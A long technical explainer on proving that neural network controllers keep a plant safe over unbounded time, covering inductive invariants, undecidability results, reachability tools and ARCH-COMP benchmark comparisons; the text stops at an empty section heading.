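# Verifying that a neural network control loop stays safe for unlimited time: abstraction and reasoning about traces

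## Why checking a neural network does not settle the safety of its control loop

A neural network controller is a trained function that turns measurements of a system into a command for it, such as a steering angle, a brake force or a sending rate for a data stream. The command changes the system, which produces new measurements, and the network runs again, often many times a second and for as long as the machine stays on. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, whether it is a car, an aircraft, a network link or a patient on an infusion pump. The network and the plant together form a control loop.

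Formal verification means proving properties of such systems for every possible case, whereas testing checks only some cases. Researchers have built strong verification tools for neural networks, but most of them examine the network alone. They check whether any input from one set can make the network produce, in a single pass, an output outside another set. This is much easier to determine than whether the car ever hits anything, which is what a passenger cares about.

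### States, traces and bad states

Verification researchers describe a loop as a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states, and a rule that gives the possible successors of each state. For a network N and a plant function f, the rule is x' = f(x, N(x)), where x is the current state and x' is the next one. Wind gusts or sensor noise can give one state several successors. A trace is a finite or infinite sequence of states in which each state after the first follows from the previous one by the rule. Positions and speeds are real numbers, so even a narrow range of starting positions contains infinitely many initial states, and an infinite trace can begin at each of them.

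A bad state is one where, for example, the car overlaps a wall or two aircraft are too close. A safety property requires that no trace from an initial state ever reaches a bad state. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) informally describe this as requiring that some "bad thing" does not happen during execution. They contrast safety with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens or keeps happening (the aircraft lands, the link goes on delivering packets). They also show how to split a requirement into a safety part and a liveness part that together are equivalent to the original.

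The exact definition of safety turns on finite beginnings. Treat a requirement as the set L of all infinite traces that satisfy it. Then L is a safety property, in the formulation of Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, if every trace outside L has some first k states that no continuation can repair. Once the car has hit the wall, nothing it does afterwards undoes the collision. A liveness property never fails in this way. An aircraft still circling after ten hours might land in the eleventh, so no finite stretch of circling refutes the claim that it eventually lands. (Add a deadline, "lands within two hours", and the requirement becomes a safety property, since at the two-hour mark a violation is visible and final.)

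One finite run that reaches an unsafe state is enough to refute a safety claim. Proving the claim requires showing that no run of any length, from any initial state, reaches an unsafe state. Safe test runs can't show this, however many there are, because any of them might become unsafe at the next step, and an untested initial state might lead to an unsafe run. If the system has finitely many states, one can explore successors until no new states appear. With real-valued states, this search may never end.

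### What a proof about one pass covers

Open-loop verification proves a property of one pass through the network for all inputs in a given set, but does not model the plant. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) writes such a property as a condition on the input, a call to the network, and a condition on the output. For a robot, the property might be that the network does not choose "right" in any state with an obstacle to the right. His aircraft example uses a collision avoidance network that scores each possible manoeuvre and chooses the one with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and its speed is at most 60, and the controlled aircraft's speed is at least 1,145, the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500.

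Such proofs are possible because a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions of its input space. Each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of these two cases at every neuron, the whole network computes one linear function. An exact verifier can work through the regions, pruning as it goes, until it finds a violating input or proves that none exists. Fifty neurons allow up to 2^50 combinations of cases, about 10^15. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

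Another approach replaces the exact set of outputs with an over-approximation, a larger set that is easier to compute. It contains every real output and possibly some that cannot occur. If this larger set contains no bad outputs, the network cannot produce one. In *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, Urban (2025) checks whether the first output of a small network always exceeds the second when its two inputs each lie between 0 and 1. Computing an interval for every neuron puts the first output between 0 and 10 and the second between −4 and 4. These ranges overlap, so the analysis raises an alarm.

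The alarm is false. One neuron in the network subtracts a value between 3 and 4 from a value between 4 and 6. Both values rise and fall with the same inputs, so their difference lies between 1 and 2, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range of 0 to 3. If the analysis represents each neuron as a formula in the inputs, the output ranges shrink to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], and the property holds.

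A verification method is sound if it never calls an unsafe system safe, and complete if it always reaches a correct verdict. The interval analysis is sound but incomplete, because the system may still be safe when the analysis raises an alarm. Checking every linear region is both sound and complete. But these properties are relative to the question being checked, so a verifier that is sound and complete for one pass through the network guarantees a correct verdict only about that pass.

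### A loop that fails although every action is small

Take a plant with a single number x as its state and a network with a single neuron:

x' = x + N(x), with N(x) = 0.1 · ReLU(x).

The loop starts at x = 0.5, and every x above 1 is bad. An open-loop verifier can prove that the network's action lies between 0 and 0.1 for all x between 0 and 1, so no single action moves the state by more than a tenth of the safe range.

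For positive x, the rule multiplies the state by 1.1 at each step. Starting from 0.5, the state passes through the safe values 0.55, 0.605, 0.666, 0.732, 0.805, 0.886 and 0.974, then reaches 1.072, which is unsafe, at step 8. The open-loop proof was correct, and a tighter proof about the size of the action would not have helped, because each output moves the state to where the next output is slightly larger, and no property of the network's output range expresses that.

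A longer test would catch this particular failure, but for any test length, some loop of this form passes the test and fails later. With 0.001 in place of 0.1, the loop first fails at step 694. Smaller positive factors delay the failure for as long as one likes, and with a factor of exactly zero the loop never fails.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) divides tools for verifying trained controllers into step-wise and multi-step. Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or policy, by trial and reward. Step-wise verification checks whether the controller selects an unsafe action at a given state. Multi-step verification checks whether any trajectory of the controller and environment together can reach an unsafe state. The survey's example is a robot with a distance sensor and three actions: forward, left and right.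 Under the step-wise requirement, the score for "forward" must stay below the higher of the other two scores for all sensor readings close to "obstacle straight ahead". Under the multi-step requirement, the robot must not be in a collision at any time t ≥ 0, from any initial state. A robot that meets the step-wise requirement can still collide, for example by turning left into a wall.

Most existing tools are step-wise. The survey's overview table labels only three entries "multi-step". Two of these give probabilistic guarantees, which bound the chance of a failure but do not exclude it. The third relies on a certificate function, a function of the state whose behaviour along every step proves the property. The table does not cover the whole field, since it omits a reachability method for neural feedback loops that the survey discusses in its text. Still, the proportion fits the judgement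 of Marzari and colleagues that step-wise tools are the most mature but cannot be used to reason about closed-loop execution. They also found no standardized benchmarks for multi-step tools, so their performance comparison covers open-loop questions.

Under the survey's definition, multi-step verification can cover a finite or an infinite horizon, and new tools often cover only a finite one. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes the number of steps T in its definition of a neural feedback system and specifies the unsafe states for each step from 0 to T. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the controller's output and moving the plant forward by one control interval, also up to a finite horizon. Such guarantees are useful for a manoeuvre that ends, such as parking. For a loop that keeps running, they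 do not cover the time after T, and raising T is difficult, partly because the errors in each enclosure tend to carry over into the next.

### A cart that never runs out of new states

The opposite difficulty arises with a loop that is perfectly safe. A cart has position p and speed v, and a one-neuron network brakes it:

p' = p + v, and v' = v − 0.5 · ReLU(v).

The cart starts at p = 0 with any speed between 0 and 0.5, and every position above 1 is bad. For a cart that rolls forward, the network halves the speed at each step. The fastest start gives this trace:

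| Step | Position p | Speed v | p + 2v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 1 |

The loop is safe for ever because the position after n steps is 1 − 1/2^n, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. With a slower start, the position approaches a lower limit, equal to twice the initial speed.

Suppose a program tries to establish this by listing the reachable set, which is the set of all states visited by some trace from an initial state. At each step, the exact set of possible states is a line segment in the plane of p and v. The segment runs from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5) at step 0, to (0.5, 0.25) at step 1, and to (0.75, 0.125) at step 2. Each new segment is flatter than all earlier ones and shares only the point (0, 0) with them. The program computes every segment exactly and finds no bad state,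 but it finds new states at every step, so it can never stop and report "safe".

A bounded check also cannot establish that a loop will stay safe. After 600 steps, neither the cart nor the loop with factor 0.001 has failed, and nothing in their records shows that the cart is safe while the other loop will fail 94 steps later.

### Inductive invariants: one step that stands for all

The sum p + 2v, shown in the rightmost column of the table, offers a solution because it does not change. It stays constant from other starts too, not only the fastest, as long as v is not negative, since p' + 2v' = (p + v) + 2 · (v/2) = p + 2v. Each trace therefore stays on the line where p + 2v equals its starting value, and all these lines lie in the region where p + 2v is at most 1.

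An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no single step leaves. If the set also contains no bad state, the loop is safe for any number of steps, because every trace starts inside the set and each step keeps it there. Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2019), in *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation*, call such a set a separating inductive invariant, because it separates the reachable states from the bad ones. When Albarghouthi turns from single passes to controllers in a changing environment, he writes that a proof has to be inductive because it must cover arbitrarily many steps of control.

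The obvious candidate for the cart is the safety requirement itself, "p is at most 1". It contains the initial states and excludes the bad ones, but a step that starts inside it can end outside. A cart at p = 1 with speed 0.5 satisfies the candidate and is at 1.5 one step later. The real cart never reaches that state, because p + 2v would be 2 there. The check therefore fails because the candidate is too weak, not because the loop is unsafe. In the one-number example, the candidate "x is at most 1" also fails (0.95 goes to 1.045), but that loop is unsafe. So we can't tell from a failed induction step alone whether the loop is unsafe or the candidate is just too weak.

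The stronger candidate "v is at least 0, and p + 2v is at most 1" passes all three tests:

- Initially p = 0 and v lies between 0 and 0.5, so p + 2v is at most 1.
- If v is at least 0, then v' = v/2 is at least 0 as well, and p' + 2v' equals p + 2v, which is at most 1.
- Any state in the set has p at most 1 − 2v, and since v is not negative, p is at most 1.

The last test depends on the clause "v is at least 0". Without it, the set would include the state p = 3, v = −1, which is bad. Such proofs typically have to establish a stronger claim than the one we care about.

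The middle test is whether some state in the set has a successor outside it, which involves only one pass through the network followed by one step of the plant. This takes a line of algebra for a network with a single neuron, and for a network with hundreds it is the kind of question that open-loop verifiers answer, with the plant's equations added to the constraints. Open-loop tools can therefore help here, but someone first has to supply the invariant that reduces safety for all time to a check of one step.

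### The right invariant in the wrong language

The reachable set of a safe loop is always a separating inductive invariant, meaning that it contains the initial states, no step leaves it, and it contains no bad state. It is also the smallest inductive invariant, so every other one over-approximates it. A tool can still fail to prove safety if it cannot represent the reachable set and the simpler sets it can represent are all too coarse.

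Suppose an analysis of the cart keeps a box, made of one interval for position and one for speed, and at each step enlarges both intervals to cover the old and new states. After one step, the box holds positions from 0 to 0.5 and speeds from 0 to 0.5. It therefore contains the state p = 0.5, v = 0.5, in which the cart has travelled half the distance and still has its full starting speed. The actual cart has always braked by then. From that impossible state, the rule leads to p = 1 and then to p = 1.25, a bad state. This path is a spurious counterexample, which means that it exists in the abstraction (the simplified model that the analysis works with) but not in the loop. Running the analysis for more steps does not help, because no bounded box is an inductive invariant of this cart. The corner with the largest position b and the largest speed d, where d is at least 0.5, always has a successor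 at position b + d, outside the box. Refinement solves this by making the abstraction more precise, in this case by also tracking p + 2v.

Sloping boundaries are not always enough either. Fijalkow and colleagues describe a point that turns around the origin by a fixed angle at each step, with the angle chosen so that the point never returns to an earlier position. Its positions fill the circle of radius 1 ever more densely. The circle is an inductive invariant, which proves that the point never reaches (3, 3). But the only inductive invariant that can be built from finitely many regions with straight edges is the whole plane, which excludes nothing. A tool restricted to straight edges therefore cannot prove this system safe.

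### What no algorithm can decide

No tool can always choose the right language and the right set, because Akintunde and colleagues proved that no algorithm settles the question for all loops. Their model couples a ReLU network to an environment whose next state is a piecewise-linear function of the current state and the network's action, possibly with several outcomes. They state requirements in computation tree logic (CTL), which can express claims about branching futures such as "on every future the goal is eventually reached" or "some future leads into a hole". Verification against CTL without a time limit is undecidable, so every program for it must give a wrong answer or no answer on some inputs.

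The proof constructs a loop that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads, writes and moves one cell at a time. Suppose the symbols are 0, 1 and 2. One real number can then store the tape to the left of the head, with the nearest cell as its first decimal digit, so a 2 followed by a 1 becomes 0.21. If the machine writes a 1 and moves right, the new number is (1 + 0.21) · 0.1 = 0.121. A second number stores the tape to the right, and the move removes its first digit. Reading a digit requires rounding down, which has jumps that a ReLU network cannot reproduce. But because no digit exceeds 2, the values to be rounded never fall just below a whole number. The network can therefore round these values correctly and make its output rise continuously in the gaps between them. The loop reaches a certain state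 exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such a loop reaches that state, because none can decide whether a Turing machine halts.

The construction needs only plain reachability in a deterministic loop, and it does not depend on an unusual plant. The plant can do all the computing while the network returns a constant, or the network can do it all while the plant copies the network's output into the next state. The construction does store a whole tape in the infinitely many digits of a single number, which no real controller can do. A loop with finitely many states is decidable in principle, but this is of little practical use. Even if the state is only two 32-bit numbers, deciding safety by trying every state can mean checking up to 2^64 of them, about 1.8 × 10^19.

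The problem becomes decidable when the number of steps is fixed. For k steps, Akintunde and colleagues write k copies of the network and the environment into one system of linear constraints. Each neuron gets a variable whose value, 0 or 1, indicates which of its two cases applies. A standard solver then decides whether the system has a solution. If each step has b possible outcomes, a requirement on all futures can make the system grow with b^k. Even this bounded problem is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

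Running the bounded check for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually finds the error in every unsafe loop of this class, because the error appears after finitely many steps. On a safe loop, the procedure runs forever. Since the problem is undecidable, no algorithm can prove safety for every safe loop in the class, but individual loops can still be proved safe, as the three-line proof for the cart shows.

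### Why a given invariant is easier to check than to find

When the plant is piecewise linear and a given candidate invariant is defined by linear inequalities, checking the candidate is a finite problem in linear arithmetic, and solvers for such problems always terminate. They may take a long time, because the check includes a pass through the network and is at least as slow in the worst case as checking the network alone.

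The search for a candidate has no such guarantee. A polyhedron here is a region bounded by any finite number of flat faces. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, September 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a program with linear arithmetic has an inductive invariant made of polyhedra, one for each program location, that excludes a given bad location. The result holds even for deterministic programs with six numerical variables. The question had been open for years, and Monniaux reported in *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (2022) that his attempts at a proof had so far failed. The theorem also applies to control loops, because if the network returns a constant, the loop's behavior depends only on the plant, which can be any such program.

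His construction takes a simple computing machine and adds counters that move along a parabola, so that the true states always lie on the curve, while any state below it leads to the bad location. If the machine halts, its run visits finitely many points, and a bounded polyhedron with enough faces can contain them all while excluding the states below the curve. If the machine runs for ever, a polyhedron that contains all its states must extend to infinity, and it can do so only along straight lines. A parabola outgrows every straight line, so the polyhedron must include some states below the curve. The program is safe in both cases, but a polyhedral proof of its safety exists if and only if the machine halts.

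Fijalkow and colleagues gave an algorithm for an easier case, in which a single linear rule is repeated without conditions and the invariant is a finite union of polyhedra that include their boundaries. They showed that the corresponding question is undecidable when there are two rules to choose from. The search also becomes decidable if the number of faces the invariant may have is fixed in advance, though Monniaux notes that the algebraic method behind this result does not scale. A program can always check every candidate in turn, which succeeds if a polyhedral invariant exists and otherwise never ends.

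Practical tools guess candidate invariants with heuristics, which can be brittle. Monniaux notes that adding a computation with no influence on the program's behaviour may be enough to make a previously successful analysis fail. A tool can also use k-induction, which requires less than a one-step invariant because it assumes k good steps in a row before checking that the next is good. A bad guess wastes computing time and may cause a false alarm, but it does not lead to a false proof, because the check afterwards is sound for any candidate.

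## Benchmark control loops checked for a fixed number of steps

Most tools that analyse the plant together with the network use forward reachability. They start from the set of initial states, compute a set that contains every state the loop can be in one step later, repeat this from the new set, and stop after a fixed number of steps. If none of these sets contains a bad state, the loop is safe for that number of steps. Otherwise the tool raises an alarm, which may be false.

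### One step at a time

Take the braking cart again, at position 0 with a speed v between 0 and 0.5. One step of the calculation goes like this:

1. Enclose the network's outputs for all states in the current set. The network reduces the speed by 0.5 · ReLU(v), which lies between 0 and 0.25. For a network with hundreds of neurons, open-loop verifiers supply such bounds.
2. Push the states and the outputs through the plant. The position becomes p + v, which lies between 0 and 0.5, and the speed becomes v minus the network's output.
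3. Enclose the result in a shape that the tool can store, such as a box, and start the next step from there.

The plant step gives too wide a range if the tool keeps only intervals. As in Urban's example, intervals lose the link between two values that rise and fall together, so the new speed comes out between −0.25 and 0.5 instead of between 0 and 0.25. Better tools keep the output as a formula in the state (here 0.5v) or, for larger networks, as two linear formulas, one below the true output and one above it.

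The last step can lose precision even when the network analysis is perfect.

### A square that grows because it turns

Suppose the state is a point in the plane, and each step of the loop rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin. The initial states form an upright square that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions. After one step, the square's corners lie on the axes, √2 (about 1.41) from the origin. A tool that stores only upright boxes has to enclose this square in a larger upright one, and the next step rotates that larger square.

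| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the box | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 5.66 | 8 | 11.3 | 16 |

After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times its original width. If every point with a first coordinate above 3 is bad, the tool raises a false alarm at step 4, although no real state gets further than 1.41 from the origin. Researchers call this growth of the box wrapping error.

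Over a full circle, the box grows more when the steps are smaller. A turn by an angle θ widens the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ, so a full circle in one-degree steps widens it about 480 times. Damping prevents this growth only if it is strong enough. Suppose each step turns the square by 45 degrees and also multiplies the distance from the origin by 0.8. After eight steps, the true square has shrunk to 17% of its original width but the box has grown by a factor of 2.7, so a loop that is converging can appear to diverge.

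One remedy is to enclose the states in a zonotope instead of a box. A zonotope is a shape built by adding line segments, such as a hexagon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. Turning a zonotope gives another zonotope, so the turn loses no precision. Another remedy, symbolic reachability, expresses the state after several steps as a formula in the initial state and puts a box around it only at the end. In the example, eight turns combine into "new state = old state", so the enclosure is exact. For nonlinear plants, the formulas only bound the state, and each further step makes the problem larger.

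Tools can also cut the initial set into pieces and follow each piece separately. If we cut the square into k by k smaller squares, each still grows 16-fold but starts smaller, and after eight steps they reach 1 + 15/k from the origin along each axis. Reducing this to 2 takes k = 15, or 225 pieces. Dividing the range of each of twelve state variables into 15 parts would give about 10^14 pieces, so a tool has to choose carefully where to cut.

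### Twelve benchmarks and how long they run

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems runs a yearly comparison of tools for loops with neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on 12 benchmarks. The organisers present it as a survey of what exists and do not rank the tools. CORA, developed at the Technical University of Munich, stores sets as polynomial zonotopes, a curved generalisation of zonotopes. Its results were as follows:

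| Benchmark | State variables | Requirement | Horizon | CORA's result (run time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | keep a safe gap | 5 s | proved (3.2 s) |
| TORA, a cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | stay in a box, or reach a goal | 20 s or 5 s | all 3 controllers proved (2.4 to 9.0 s) |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | reach a goal | 10 s | proved (8.0 s) |
| Vertical aircraft collision avoidance | 4 | avoid a near collision | 10 s | 3 cases proved, 5 refuted (under 1 s each) |
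| Single pendulum | 2 | stay in an angle range from 0.5 s on | 1 s | proved (4.1 s) |
| Double pendulum | 4 | stay in a box | 1 s or 0.4 s | 1 undecided, 1 refuted (5.6 s each) |
| Airplane | 12 | limit sideways drift and tilt | 2 s | refuted (6.8 s) |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | avoid a box | 3 s | proved (5.2 s) |
| Quadrotor | 12 | settle at an altitude | 5 s | proved (33.4 s) |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | respect a speed limit | 40 s | undecided (95.0 s) |
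| Robot navigation | 4 | avoid an obstacle, reach a goal | 6 s | 2 controllers proved (411.6 s and 2.3 s) |
| Cart-pole | 4 | be balanced from 8 s on | 10 s | proved for a smaller initial set (227.2 s) |

That makes 14 proofs, 7 refutations and 2 undecided cases. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA confirms the violation with a reachability calculation, because rounding errors make simulation alone unsound.

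Some of the proofs in the table cover only part of the benchmark problem. For the cart-pole, the CORA team shrank the initial set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of its volume. In the collision avoidance benchmark, a pilot may choose among several accelerations at each step, but CORA's runs fix the choice to the middle one or the worst one. On the docking benchmark, the simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set "explodes over time", as the square did in the example.

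How hard a control loop is to verify depends heavily on how its controller was trained. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but one took 180 times as long to verify as the other. The one that took longer was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, training updated the weights on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points.

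A year earlier, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks and horizons, the longest of which was 40 seconds. CORA reached the same verdict in all 23 cases.

### Branch-and-bound over the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* offers a method for choosing the cuts. Its program, CLIPPER, chains together T copies of the network and the plant, so that T steps become one computation from the initial state to the last. It computes lower and upper linear bounds for each nonlinear part, such as a neuron or a plant term like speed times the cosine of the heading, and propagates them through the computation on a graphics processor. If the bounds are too loose to prove the requirement and CLIPPER finds no counterexample, it splits the problem in two and tries again on each part, until it has proved every part or found a real violation. The best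 open-loop verifiers also use this method, called branch-and-bound.

Splitting works because linear bounds fit a curve better over a shorter interval. For x between −1 and 1, the tightest pair of parallel lines around x² is y = 0 and y = 1, with a vertical gap of 1. On the half from 0 to 1, the lines y = x and y = x − 1/4 enclose the curve with a vertical gap of 1/4.

CLIPPER can split the set of states at any step of the run, or fix a neuron to one of its two cases. It chooses the split that it estimates will improve the final bound the most. On two benchmarks, with a limit of 96 pieces, allowing splits at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set.

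They tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from nine of the ARCH systems, against five other tools. Two of these, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, encode the loop as linear constraints with some whole-number variables. Eight of the instances have a requirement that holds, as far as sampling could tell. The table gives the seconds each tool needed to prove it, with a dash where it gave no proof:

| Instance | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
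|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 | 111.0 |
| TORA, stay in a box | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562.0 | 984.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3941.0 | 16348.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | – | – |
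| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The tool solved ten of 12 instances and CORA solved eight, but the tool's ten include four whose requirement is false, where "solved" means only that it computed the reachable sets. On the eight instances in the table, the tool solved six and CORA solved five. The tool's speed-up over OvertPoly and OVERTVerify is more impressive, at 24 to 1,400 times on the three instances in the table that they can handle.

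CORA is faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and on both navigation instances. In all three, the vehicle turns, which rotates the set of states, and CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which fit a rotated set loosely. *Closing the Loop* gives this wrapping error as the likely reason CLIPPER is slower. CLIPPER compensates with more splits, which take time.

On these benchmarks, the network seems easier to analyze than the plant, whose equations caused most of the error. CLIPPER never split on a neuron. In the first pass, only seven of the unicycle controller's 500 neurons could be in either of their two cases over the sets involved.

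A harder test for the network analysis was an emergency braking system whose controller works from camera-like images. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided its distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER's developers settled 1,116 of these, but 1,105 could be settled without analyzing the network, because the car has room to stop even if the controller never brakes. The other 11 needed the network analysis, and 2,752 cells remain undecided.

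Any such proof also holds only for one mathematical model of the plant. CORA's competition proofs model the plant in continuous time, whereas *Closing the Loop* updates it in discrete steps, with next state = current state + rate of change × step length. In the discrete version, three requirements that CORA had proved (the single pendulum and two TORA goals) are false, and no tool could prove the quadrotor safe. Within the competition, immrax treats the network as if it ran continuously instead of once per control period, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute differing results on the single pendulum and attitude control to this.

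### Starting from the bad states

A tool can also work backwards and compute which states lead to a bad one. If none of them is an initial state, the loop is safe for the number of steps covered. Far fewer tools do this, because running a network backwards is hard. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 may have had any negative input, so a single output can come from infinitely many inputs, spread over many of the network's linear regions. The bounds on a network are also tight only for a small set of inputs. That set is already known in a forward analysis, but a backward analysis has to find it, so it must begin with every state in which the system might ever operate.

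Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, repeatedly shrink a box containing the states from which the next state can lie in the target. In each round, a solver computes the smallest and largest values of each state variable among these states, which set the sides of the new box. The bounds on the network and plant are tighter inside this box, so the next round gives a smaller one. The program stops when a round shrinks the box by less than about 1%, or after ten rounds.

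For the attitude benchmark, the operating region has a volume of about 593,000. After five backward steps, the older method HyBReach-MILP returned a set of 373,000, which rules out barely a third of the region. The new method returned 25,700 without the repetition and 125 with it. (HyBReach-MILP often hit its time limit, which explains part of the difference.)

With disturbances such as wind, a state may lead to a given set under some disturbances but not others. Proving that the loop avoids a bad set requires finding every state that could reach it under some disturbance, so the computed set may include extra states but must not miss any. Proving that the loop reaches a goal requires finding states that reach it under every disturbance, so the computed set may leave out some of these states but must not include any others. FABRIC finds such inner sets by sampling. It keeps the sampled states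 whose successors all land in the goal, fits a box among them, and accepts the box only if a forward calculation proves that every state in it reaches the goal under every disturbance.

FABRIC splits a horizon of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. To show that the loop reaches a goal, the forward set after F steps must lie inside the inner set computed backwards from the goal. To show that the loop avoids a bad set, no forward set may overlap the bad set, and the last forward set must also contain no state that may reach the bad set within B steps. At least three quarters of the steps are forward because a backward step takes more computation.

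Akinwande and colleagues compared this with purely forward analysis on three loops taken from the ARCH benchmarks, with controllers they had trained themselves in three sizes. One forward run settles both the goal and the bad set, while FABRIC needs a run for each, so the fair comparison is with the sum of its two runs:

| Loop | State variables | Steps (forward + backward) | Forward only | FABRIC, both runs |
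|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 15 + 5 | 2 to 3 s | 17 to 26 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 47 + 3 | 1,158 to 2,928 s | 521 to 793 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 8 + 2 | 5,823 to 7,223 s | 10,808 to 14,841 s |

The combination clearly helps on the unicycle, which has the longest horizon. On attitude control, it is faster only if the proof about the bad set is all that is needed. In principle, a backward search proves safety for all time if it runs out of new states before reaching an initial state. This is practical when the states are quantized into finitely many. FABRIC goes back at most five steps and does not claim to prove safety for all time.

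### What fifty safe steps leave open

A bounded proof can be enough for the unicycle, which has to reach a small region within 10 seconds. If it then parks or another program takes over, this controller's behaviour after 10 seconds does not matter. Refutations also carry over to longer horizons, since an airplane that tilts too far within its first 2 seconds is unsafe over any longer flight.

Adaptive cruise control is different because drivers leave it on for hours. An hour contains 36,000 control steps, and CORA's proof covers only the first 50. A longer calculation would cover more steps, but still a finite number.

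The five-second proof also cannot be repeated end to end, because it assumes that the car in front starts at about 32 metres per second, and after five seconds of braking that car has slowed to about 23. Each later five-second stretch therefore needs a new proof from a new set of states. Only a few such stretches would make sense, because in the benchmark's equations the car in front never stops braking and is rolling backwards after about 16 seconds. A guarantee without a time limit first requires specifying what the car in front may do for the rest of the drive. Even then, the calculation can prove safety for unlimited time only if, at some step, the new enclosure fits inside the sets already covered.

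## Adaptive cruise control and cart-pole: enclosing all reachable states in polyhedra

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) built a tool that checks after every step whether the new enclosure fits inside the earlier ones. They present it as the first method for proving that a neural network keeps a dynamical system safe for unbounded time. They tested it on a bouncing ball, a car that follows another car, and a cart that balances a pole.

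### When the calculation can stop

The tool uses abstract interpretation, which represents sets of states with a limited class of shapes, such as boxes, and replaces each program step with an operation on these shapes that keeps every state the step can actually lead to. Urban's interval analysis did this for a single pass through a network. For a loop, the analysis applies the operation repeatedly, producing sets X₀, X₁, X₂, …, where Xₖ over-approximates the states the loop can be in after k steps.

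After each step k, the tool makes two checks:

- Xₖ lies inside the union of X₀ to Xₖ₋₁.
- None of the sets up to Xₖ contains a bad state.

If both checks succeed, the loop is safe forever, because the union of X₀ to Xₖ₋₁ is an inductive invariant. The union contains the initial states, and it also contains the successors of all its states. Successors of states in each set lie in the next set, and Xₖ, which contains the successors of states in Xₖ₋₁, is inside the union by the first check. This method does not require guessing the invariant in advance.

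If one of the sets contains a bad state, the tool stops without a verdict. Otherwise it continues, possibly forever. Larger sets make the first check easier to pass but are more likely to contain bad states, so the difficulty is to enlarge the sets only where this doesn't cause any of them to include a bad state.

### Faces only in chosen directions

Bacci and colleagues store sets of states as template polyhedra. A template is a finite list of directions, each given by a weighted sum of the state variables, such as p + 2v. For each direction, the tool computes the largest value of the sum over the set and stores only that number. These numbers define the smallest polyhedron around the set whose faces are all perpendicular to directions in the template.

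A box is a special case whose directions are each variable and its negative, which give the variable's upper and lower limits. An octagon adds the sums and differences of each pair of variables. A template can also have fewer directions than a box, and the polyhedron then extends to infinity on any side that no direction limits.

On the braking cart, whose network halves the speed at every step, the choice of template decides whether the calculation ends:

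| Step | Box: largest p | Box: largest v | Template: largest p + 2v | Template: largest v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.125 | closed | closed |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.0625 | | |

This calculation keeps a separate box for each step instead of one growing box, so it avoids the false alarm described earlier. But every new box includes a position that no earlier box contains, so the first check never succeeds.

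The template on the right has the directions p + 2v, v and −v. The set for step 0 contains all states with p + 2v at most 1 and v between 0 and 0.5. One step later, the limit on p + 2v is unchanged and v lies between 0 and 0.25, so the new set fits inside the old one and the calculation stops. The old set is the invariant from the earlier hand proof with an upper limit on v added, so it contains no bad state. The polyhedron has no lower limit on position, so it includes a cart at −1,000, but this is acceptable because only positions above 1 are bad.

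### One step as an optimisation problem

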